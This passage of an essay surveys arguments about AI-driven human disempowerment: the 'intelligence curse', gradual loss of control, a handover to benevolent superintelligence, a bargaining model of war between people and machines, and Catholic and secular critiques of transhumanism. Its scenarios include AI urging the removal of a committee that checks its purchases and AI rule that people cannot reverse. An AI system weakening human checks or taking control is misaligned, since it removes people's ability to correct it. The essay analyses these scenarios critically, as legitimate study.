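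If the voters give in, the companies keep more of their income and have more to spend on the next campaign. In this example, no AI system has disobeyed an order or tried to take power.

### Oil states that stayed democratic

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a country that relies on AI instead of human workers to one that lives on oil. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the position of the powerful. A government with enough oil can do without the taxes. Countries rich in natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than others, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

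Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be worse than the resource curse, because oil runs out and somebody has to pump it, whereas AI would keep improving and could replace officials and soldiers as well as workers. They would worry even if some jobs always went to people. Parents may still want a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has little reason to pay for schools.

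In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when revenue looks more like that of Norway, which gets about 30% from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%. But Norway is one of the world's most secure democracies, with a generous welfare state, so a country could show this warning sign without suffering from the curse.

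Norway had held elections for generations before it found oil in 1969, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. Norway therefore shows that an established democracy can cope with a large income that doesn't come from its people, but not what would happen if the country no longer needed their work or taxes.

Alaska is a closer match for the country in the table. For decades, oil supplied more than four-fifths of the state's unrestricted revenue. Alaska has no state income tax and pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. When politicians asked in 1999 whether they could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83% of voters said no, and the politicians backed down. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Votes protected the payments for a long time but didn't guarantee them. The US constitution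 also protects Alaskans, and they can move to another state.

Botswana shows that a young democracy can survive sudden wealth. It found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held regular elections since. The party that had governed from the start lost in 2024 and left office peacefully.

Larger comparisons have produced conflicting results. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, found that oil tends to make governments less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect.

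Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on two dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained desperately poor. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share more of their wealth when they feel more threatened, and Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 in the middle of a rebellion. If AI made rebellion hopeless, a ruler in his position would lose that reason to share.

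### Whether people could keep control

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from what people want even if people owned the AI systems and every system followed its instructions. For example, a director might tell her company's AI to keep the firm profitable. The AI advises her to abolish the committee that checks its purchases, because a rival has done so and now fills orders in a minute instead of a day. She can refuse, but she will lose customers. If she agrees, people will have one less decision to make, even though the AI did what she asked.

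They also doubt that owning capital is enough to preserve people's influence, and cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to industrialists despite being far richer at first. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a landowner today can easily buy shares in the new industries. But most people own few shares, so their lack of capital may be a bigger worry than the risk that capital owners lose power.

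The argument can therefore apply even if AI does what people want, but it assumes that people can't agree to limit the competition between them. Vinge thought nobody could stop the singularity for the same reason. AI might make such agreements easier. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, it could warn them about what they stood to lose, negotiate with other people's advisers and check that nobody cheated. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more wealth a limit costs, the more people gain by evading it, and countries that accept it may fall behind those that don't.

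Another reason for hope is that institutions have survived earlier losses of bargaining power. The United States stopped conscripting soldiers in 1973, and young men kept the vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies replaced people only in narrow tasks. No society has yet stopped needing nearly everyone at once. Young men no longer needed as soldiers were still needed as workers and taxpayers, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive them.

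People might also revolt. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing many feedback loops that worsen disempowerment and none that would slow it. He thinks a smooth transition to a society ruled by technology is unlikely, because people have repeatedly organised against disruptive machines. The workers whom AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them organise, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for protection against AI.

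Jedlička also expects the transition to differ between countries. The European Union's labour protections might soften the shock, while China's Communist Party could control how quickly AI spreads. He also imagines a "social singularity", in which people's expectation of the technological singularity causes an upheaval large enough to redirect AI development or prevent the technological singularity altogether.

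His historical examples only partly support him. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in 1811–12, and the machines stayed in use. The Swing Riots of 1830, in which farm labourers broke threshing machines, may have achieved more. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform the following year. But the rioters had influence because those in power feared them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automated policing to remove that fear.

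Whether a revolt could succeed may therefore depend on when it happens. People have the most power to resist while employers and armies still need them, but AI may not yet have done them much harm. By the time most people have a strong reason to revolt, a strike may no longer cause much disruption.

### Comfort without control

Some people who build AI expect humanity to lose control and think this might turn out fairly well. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a developer at a large AI company who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligence, which he hoped would be benevolent. This wasn't the outcome he preferred, but he thought it much better than everybody dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier, and many people she met there considered benevolent rule by AI one of the better possibilities, though these conversations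 can't show how common the view is across the industry.

Supporters of handing control to an AI want humanity to survive, unlike those who would hand the future to a successor and accept human extinction. Scott Alexander, for example, has written that he would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were satisfied that it was fully on their side. *AI 2040*, a proposal by several well-known AI safety researchers, describes such a handover in more detail.

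Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Alexander worries about the opposite mistake. In a letter Torres quotes, he writes that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". But "childhood" describes the handover at least as well, since guardians make the important decisions for children.

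People in that world would be obsolete in the sense that they had lost their influence, however comfortable they were. It is less clear how much each of them would miss it. One voter among millions almost never changes the result of an election. A farmer under a dictatorship has no real vote, and would probably be delighted if a kind and competent AI replaced the dictator.

However, people couldn't take their power back after a handover. Airline passengers give up control for only a few hours, and voters only until the next election, but people would depend permanently on the AI staying kind and being right about what is good for them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could always change his mind.

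A supporter of the handover could reply that a truly benevolent AI would see how much people value running their own affairs, and would leave most decisions to them. People might then have more say over their lives than they do now. But they would have it only with the AI's permission, and the AI could overrule them when it was sure that what they wanted would be bad for them.

### Whether a handover would start a war

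Torres argues that people who want to hand control to a superintelligence haven't thought about how that would happen. Torres believes that practically all of the 8.3 billion people alive would object, and suspects that trying to impose it would provoke a war. Torres raises war only as a possibility, and supports opposing the plan only through debate and persuasion. Near-unanimity is a lot to assume, but a large majority might well object.

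Widespread anger doesn't by itself explain why two sides would fight instead of making a deal. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* addresses this question with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why countries fight even though fighting harms both. Suppose people and machines are dividing something worth 100, a war would leave each side 10 worse off, and people have a 60% chance of winning everything. War is then worth 50 to people (60 minus 10) and 30 to the machines (40 minus 10), so any deal that gives people between 50 and 70 is better for both.

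A deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each will demand at least 60 of the 100 available, so no split can satisfy both. According to the paper, such misjudgements are especially likely between people and AI because it is hard to measure what AI systems can do or see how they work.

A deal can also fail because one side can't trust the other to keep it. Suppose people expect their chance of winning to fall to 10% next year. The machines could then reopen the deal and demand at least 80, leaving people with 20 at most. People might therefore do better to fight now for an expected 50. Gradual disempowerment would shift power in this way, which gives anyone who sees it coming a reason to act early.

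But people need an opponent and an occasion to fight. A public handover like the one in *AI 2040* would provide both. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe might not provide either, because it consists of thousands of separate decisions, most of which seem sensible to the people who make them. Torres's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a planned handover than to a gradual loss of influence.

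War could also break out between countries. *The Singleton Paradox* considers a "singleton", a single AI that makes the central decisions for a whole society. Such an AI might end war, or it might cause one between those who have a singleton and those still trying to build one. A government that expected a rival to finish first would face the same choice between fighting now and bargaining later from a weaker position.

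AI companies have already faced some violence. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a suspect outside OpenAI's offices. But this was one attacker, and a war takes weapons, organisation and usually a government. The governments best able to fight one are racing each other to develop AI, so for now a war over it seems more likely between them than between the public and the machines.

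## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical against transhumanism and the dispute over human limits

People who had lost their influence to a kind and competent AI might still live comfortably, but whether they would live well depends on what makes a human life good. Pope Leo XIV answers that question in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching) about AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his letter on the condition of workers. In the third chapter, Leo XIV rejects transhumanism and argues that people often flourish through the limits that transhumanists want to remove.

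### What Leo objects to

Leo compares transhumanism and posthumanism to islands in an archipelago because they are distinct but share assumptions about technology and a wish to transcend human limits. He says transhumanists want to use medicine, bodily engineering, devices and algorithms to increase what people can do. The more radical posthumanists deny that humans are the centre of the world. They look forward to hybrids of people, machines and the environment, and even to a new evolutionary stage in which humanity surpasses itself.

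*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a document from earlier in 2026 by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, distinguishes transhumanists from posthumanists more sharply. It describes transhumanists as people who put the human individual first and want that individual to live for ever. It says posthumanists in the strict sense doubt that any "human form" deserves to be preserved. In transhumanists' own usage, someone who wants to become posthuman is a transhumanist. Many academic posthumanists dislike that ambition and mainly want people to see themselves as one species among many.

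Leo accepts technology that relieves suffering, but he objects to treating the human being as something to perfect or surpass, because that makes it easier to see some lives as "less useful, less desirable or less worthy". People might then justify sacrificing the most vulnerable for the good of the species.

Some history supports him. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and in the twentieth century American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had judged unfit to have children. But the Transhumanist Declaration leaves decisions about enhancement to individuals, and better medicine has not generally made societies harsher towards disabled people. The United States passed its main disability rights law in 1990, after decades in which vaccines and surgery had prevented much disability.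 Wanting to make people more capable doesn't necessarily lead to contempt for the less capable. Much depends on who makes the decisions and what happens to people who refuse.

The Commission is most persuasive about people who refuse enhancement. It fears a split between an enhanced, perhaps immortal humanity and a "primitive" one, and points out that many institutions, such as hospitals and schools, grew out of needs that people share. A healthy voter who pays for cancer wards today is partly insuring herself. If the richest tenth of a country could buy bodies that never got cancer, they would be paying for those wards only for other people's benefit, and some of them would vote to stop funding them.

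### Why limits might be worth keeping

Leo's case for limits goes roughly like this:

1. Illness, old age, failure and loss make people depend on one another.
2. People learn compassion and generosity through this dependence, and some of them come to God.
3. Compassion, love and faith matter more than power, intelligence or control.
4. A project to remove every limit would therefore destroy the conditions for what matters most.

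The second step is often true, although suffering makes some people bitter. But a limit can lead to something good without being necessary for it. A house fire may bring neighbours together, but that is no reason to leave faulty wiring in place. Leo agrees that people should try to alleviate suffering, so he needs some way to tell which limits to keep.

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a check on arguments like this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Anyone who thinks that more of something would be bad should say whether less would be good and, if not, why the present amount is about right. World life expectancy was about 32 years in 1900 and is about 73 now. Few people think that returning to 32 would make humanity more compassionate. Someone who opposes raising life expectancy beyond 73 therefore needs a reason that would not have applied equally well at 32.

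A much longer life would also still be finite. People who lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's calculation, would still fail at things, lose friends and eventually die, so they would have plenty of occasions to look after one another.

Leo makes the stronger claim that eliminating suffering entirely would extinguish love and desire. This is plausible for grief, since a father who felt nothing when his daughter died would not have loved her as parents now love their children. But people could keep the capacity for grief and still treat her disease, so the argument counts against engineering away painful feelings and hardly at all against research on ageing.

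The Commission applies the same idea to disability. It holds that dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life, though it doesn't claim that God directly wills congenital disabilities. It also holds that a disability can be inseparable from who someone is. Many Deaf people would agree, since they see deafness as membership in a community with its own language. Others with disabilities would take a cure immediately. Letting each person choose would respect both groups, but a community would still lose something if it shrank because most of its members chose a cure.

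Readers who don't share Leo's faith can accept some of his premises and not others.

| Claim by Leo or the Commission | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Every person has infinite dignity because God wills and loves them | Faith |
| An immortal soul gives the body its human form | Faith |
| People reach fulfilment through God's grace | Faith |
| Seeing people as things to perfect makes it easier to neglect the weakest | Evidence about societies |
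| Weakness and loss can teach compassion | Experience |
| Ending all suffering would end love | An argument about what love is |

The claim about dignity protects the people Leo worries about most. If dignity comes from God, a newborn, a professor and a man with advanced dementia all have it equally, whatever they can do. Secular thinkers who base dignity on reason or some other ability have more trouble reaching that conclusion.

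Leo thinks people can become "more than human" through grace, a free gift by which God draws them into his own life. The Commission finds the idea in Dante, who coined a verb for passing beyond the human in the first canto of the *Paradiso*. The Commission distinguishes surpassing that fulfils human nature from surpassing that replaces or suppresses it. For everyday life, Leo recommends care. He would judge a civilisation by the attention it gives to children and the old, and AI by whether it makes life "more human", a test he takes from John Paul II.

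### Fukuyama, Habermas and Bostrom's reply

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama defended human limits without appealing to God. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that equal rights depend on a shared human nature. "Factor X" was his name for the essential quality he believed remains when you set aside everything that varies between people, such as skin colour, wealth and talent. He located it in the way reason, language and other abilities combine in a whole person, rather than in any one of them. If biotechnology altered that whole, he argued, enhanced people might claim superior rights. In 2004, when *Foreign Policy* magazine asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, he chose transhumanism. He warned that good and bad traits are hard to separate, so people who never felt jealousy might never feel love.

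That warning is a sensible reason for caution about changing human emotions. Factor X is less helpful, because some people with severe brain damage lack several of the abilities it consists of. Fukuyama has to explain why these people have the same rights as everyone else, a problem Leo avoids.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people can regard one another as equals partly because nobody designed anybody else. Suppose parents select genes to make their daughter musical. She can argue with them about piano lessons and eventually quit, but she can't undo their choice of genes, and she may wonder whether her love of music is really her own. Habermas would permit genetic treatment of serious disease, since parents can reasonably assume the child would consent.

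A critic can reply that her genes would otherwise have been a matter of chance, and she would have had no say in that either. Habermas answers that genes set by chance don't reflect anyone's plans for her. Even if he is right, his argument leaves adults free to alter themselves, which is most of what transhumanists ask for. The argument would apply more strongly to digital minds, because their designers could choose their wishes as well as their talents.

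Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) distinguished two fears that opponents of enhancement often combine: that becoming posthuman would degrade the people who did it, and that posthumans would threaten everyone else. Bostrom answered the first by arguing that dignity need not belong only to humans in their present form. It can mean a moral status that forbids others to treat someone as a mere thing, or an excellence such as composure and self-command, and a posthuman could have either. A hunter-gatherer might think people with writing, cities and modern medicine were already posthuman, yet few city dwellers feel they have lost their dignity.

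This is a good reply to Fukuyama, who has to say which change would be fatal. Bostrom's answer to the second fear is weaker. He observed that societies already contain people of very unequal ability, and that laws and institutions restrain the strong. But they might not restrain a being thousands of times more capable. Posthumans could have dignity and deserve people's respect without respecting people in return.

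Leo and Bostrom may disagree less about enhanced humans than they seem to. If a person's dignity comes from God's love, then a child with edited genes has as much dignity as any other child. They would disagree more about artificial minds, because Bostrom thinks some of these could deserve moral concern, while the Commission holds that each new person requires a direct act of God.

### Vallor and the missing blueprint

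Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that there is a fixed human nature to protect or upgrade. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) and *The AI Mirror* (2024), she draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that people, unlike stones or tigers, have to make themselves. Cooking, writing and law changed what it meant to be human, and people developed them without a plan.

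Vallor doesn't conclude that people should change whatever they can. Someone who could become almost anything would have to know what was worth wanting, and Ortega feared that modern people, with more technical means than anyone before them, were losing the ability to wish for anything in particular. Vallor thinks that choosing well takes practical wisdom, which people gain by practising virtues such as humility, courage and care. She also thinks AI could make this harder. Systems trained on records of the past work like a mirror, so people who let them make decisions may repeat old patterns just when they need new ones.

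Vallor doesn't have to identify an essential human quality, as Fukuyama does, but she still needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. She draws on what Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddhists agreed on about living well. All of them were describing people who age, feel pain and die. Courage would mean something different to a person who could be restored from a backup, and it might hardly matter. These traditions may therefore be least useful for judging the largest changes.

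The Commission partly agrees with Vallor. It describes identity as both a gift and a task, and accepts that nobody comes into existence fully defined. But it also believes in a given human form, so it holds that some changes would distort a person even if that person wanted them. Vallor would have to judge a memory implant by its effects on people's characters and relationships, and might approve of one version and reject another.

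### Whether the singularity is a religion

Leo accuses transhumanists of promising salvation by purely technical means. Scholars who don't share his reasons have also noticed transhumanism's resemblance to religion. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, compared Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writers in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Both groups feel trapped in a world of decay, expect a perfect world to replace it soon, and hope to live there in new, purified bodies. The modern writers expect evolution and engineering, rather than God, to bring this about.

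The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn studied at the Moody Bible Institute in Chicago, lost her Christian faith, and some years later became absorbed in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she describes finding in Kurzweil's book the hopes she had given up, including resurrection, expressed in scientific terms.

O'Gieblyn also traced direct links between the two. The word "transhuman" entered English in 1814 through Henry Cary's translation of Dante, in the passage the Commission cites. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and friend of Huxley's, imagined evolution joining human minds together and leading them to God. The Vatican warned Catholics against his books in 1962.

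The Commission compares transhumanism to Gnosticism, an ancient heresy whose followers wanted to free the spirit from the body and the material world. The comparison suits Moravec, who regarded everything about a person except the pattern as jelly, but not people who want to slow ageing, since they hope to keep their bodies longer.

None of this shows that the singularity won't happen. People imagined flying like angels for thousands of years, and their reasons had no bearing on whether an aeroplane would work. Good's argument depends partly on how quickly research gets harder, which a believer and an atheist would measure in the same way. Leo could hardly use the resemblance alone as an objection, because he thinks people are right to hope for something more than human, though he thinks they are looking for it in the wrong place.

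The resemblance gives outsiders a reason to check for wishful thinking. Someone who badly wants to see his dead father again may accept weak evidence that he will. If hope were driving the forecasts, forecasters might tend to predict that the singularity would arrive just within their own lifetimes. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 forecasts of human-level AI and found no sign of this. More than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in, which suggests guesswork more than wishful thinking.

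Kurzweil has kept his date for human-level AI but postponed his dates for defeating ageing, so there is more reason to suspect wishful thinking in his predictions about ageing than in those about AI.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) sets aside the dangers of superintelligence and supposes the transhumanist hope has come true. He imagines a "solved world" in which machines do whatever people want and no practical purpose requires human effort, and asks what people would then live for.

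Bostrom separates two problems. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work, which Restrepo's model also describes. Bostrom thinks people could cope with it by building a culture of leisure, in which schools taught children to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs. Deep redundancy arrives when machines are also better at what people do in their free time. In *Deep Utopia*, a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) gives two examples. Tiny robots could keep you fit while you slept, so you would not need to exercise. AI could write new knowledge directly into your brain, so you would not need to study.

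Learning might remain necessary for some time. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom explained that a machine that puts knowledge directly into the brain would have to read millions or even trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging anything else. Until a mature superintelligence can do that, people will still have to read books. He also suggested that people with very long lives might save some of their ignorance, like a rare bottle of champagne, so that they have something left to discover.

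Deep redundancy matters because many pastimes are partly useful. *A Solved World*, a review in Arena Magazine, observes that activities people think they value for their own sake lose their appeal when nobody benefits from them. A gardener who enjoys digging would probably enjoy it less if a machine could produce a better garden overnight.

In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft insides in shape. Without those needs, he said, people might become "contented pleasure blobs". This is close to Leo's view that people need limits, but Bostrom thinks people could choose new limits to replace the ones they were born with.

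Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against a pointless life:

1. *Pleasure.* Bostrom thinks people dismiss this too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress.
2. *Rich experience.* People could take pleasure in beauty, truth and goodness, with minds better able to appreciate them.
3. *Activity for its own sake.* They could do things as well as contemplate them.
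4. *Artificial purpose.* They could set themselves a goal and forbid the short cuts, as golfers do when they refuse to carry the ball to the hole.
5. *Ties to other people and to traditions.* If a friend asks you to write a speech for her wedding, she may be disappointed to get one from a machine, however good it is.

He also expects people to notice weaker reasons for action, such as honouring their ancestors, once the urgent ones are gone.

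Artificial purposes can move people. Kirkus Reviews cites Bostrom's remark that more people cheer a football goal than the eradication of a disease. But Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, doubts that sport would survive in a solved world. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much they would lift, nobody would need to hold a weightlifting contest. If athletes could buy their bodies, the richest would win. These problems are serious for professional sport but less so for amateurs, since most people who run marathons today know they won't win.

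Alexander has similar doubts about religious practice. Bostrom counts it among the best purposes left because a robot can't fast on someone's behalf. But a superintelligence might settle which religion, if any, is true, and if it proved one of them, worship could become a chore. People with no unmet needs would also have little to pray for.

Alexander prefers zones where the machines don't help, an idea Bostrom mentions only briefly. A climber there would face a real risk of death. Suppose he falls into a crevasse and shouts that he has changed his mind. If the machines rescue him, the risk was never real, and if they don't, they let him die when they could easily have saved him. Leo's limits don't raise this problem, because nobody chose them. A woman who nurses her dying mother didn't choose the illness as a source of meaning and can't call it off.

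Some philosophers would say that even a life full of all five things lacks meaning. Hammerton explains that on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a solved world could not do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton accepts this as one plausible theory but objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh different kinds of value against each other, so it is unclear whether a great deal of beauty makes up for a lack of meaning.

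The Catholic idea of heaven puts Leo in a similar position. The saints have no illness to treat and no necessary work, and they spend eternity loving God. If people could flourish only through weakness and need, heaven would be worse than earth. Leo can answer that the saints have something to love that no machine could supply, but that premise requires faith. A non-believer who finds Bostrom's utopia empty needs a different explanation of what it lacks.

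### A bedtime story

Leo lists reading stories to a child among the simple acts through which people learn to care for one another. A father might, for example, read to his six-year-old daughter on the evenings when he isn't working late.

Under shallow redundancy, he has no job, so he can read to her every evening. If his household has an income, the two of them are probably better off. The nursery assistant who used to read to twenty children for a wage has lost more, although she can still read to her niece.

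Under deep redundancy, a machine also reads better than he does. It can detect which words the girl half understands and when she is frightened, and it never gets tired and skips a page. Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's remark that you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

The first four of Bostrom's sources don't help the father much, because they are benefits to him. He may enjoy reading to his daughter, find the story beautiful, value the activity for its own sake and make it a rule to do it without help. But if he reads badly to give himself a purpose, he uses up her evening, whereas a golfer who avoids short cuts harms nobody.

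The fifth source does better, because if the girl wants her father to read to her, no machine can give her what she wants. A machine may read better, but being read to by her father is also time spent with him. Bostrom told Bi that continuing a relationship between two particular people has value, even if a robot could take the parent's place without anyone noticing.

This answer depends on the girl wanting him there, and she might not. A child who had heard every story from a patient and brilliant machine since birth might prefer the machine, and her existing relationship would then be with it. Bostrom concedes that a generation raised with such companions may see the objection to them as their elders' hang-up. In a world where people can redesign minds, her father could also make her want him, but a wish he installed so that he would feel wanted would be a poor substitute for her own.

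Even if she does want him, she doesn't need him. She will miss him when he is ill, but she will learn to read just as well. Many grandparents are already in this position, with grandchildren who would be fed, taught and put to bed without them, and most don't seem to find their visits pointless. Being wanted is apparently enough to give people a good deal of purpose, which is evidence for Bostrom's optimism.

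His answer works least well for people whom nobody in particular wants. A bus driver with no family and few friends is useful to several hundred strangers a day, and he may be proud of it. If a machine drives the bus, he can still have pleasure, beauty and golf, but he loses his main connection with other people. The Commission would tell him that God wants him and that nobody is superfluous. If he doesn't believe that, he will depend on other people to seek him out. They will have much more time for that than they do now, but they could also leave it to machines to keep him company.
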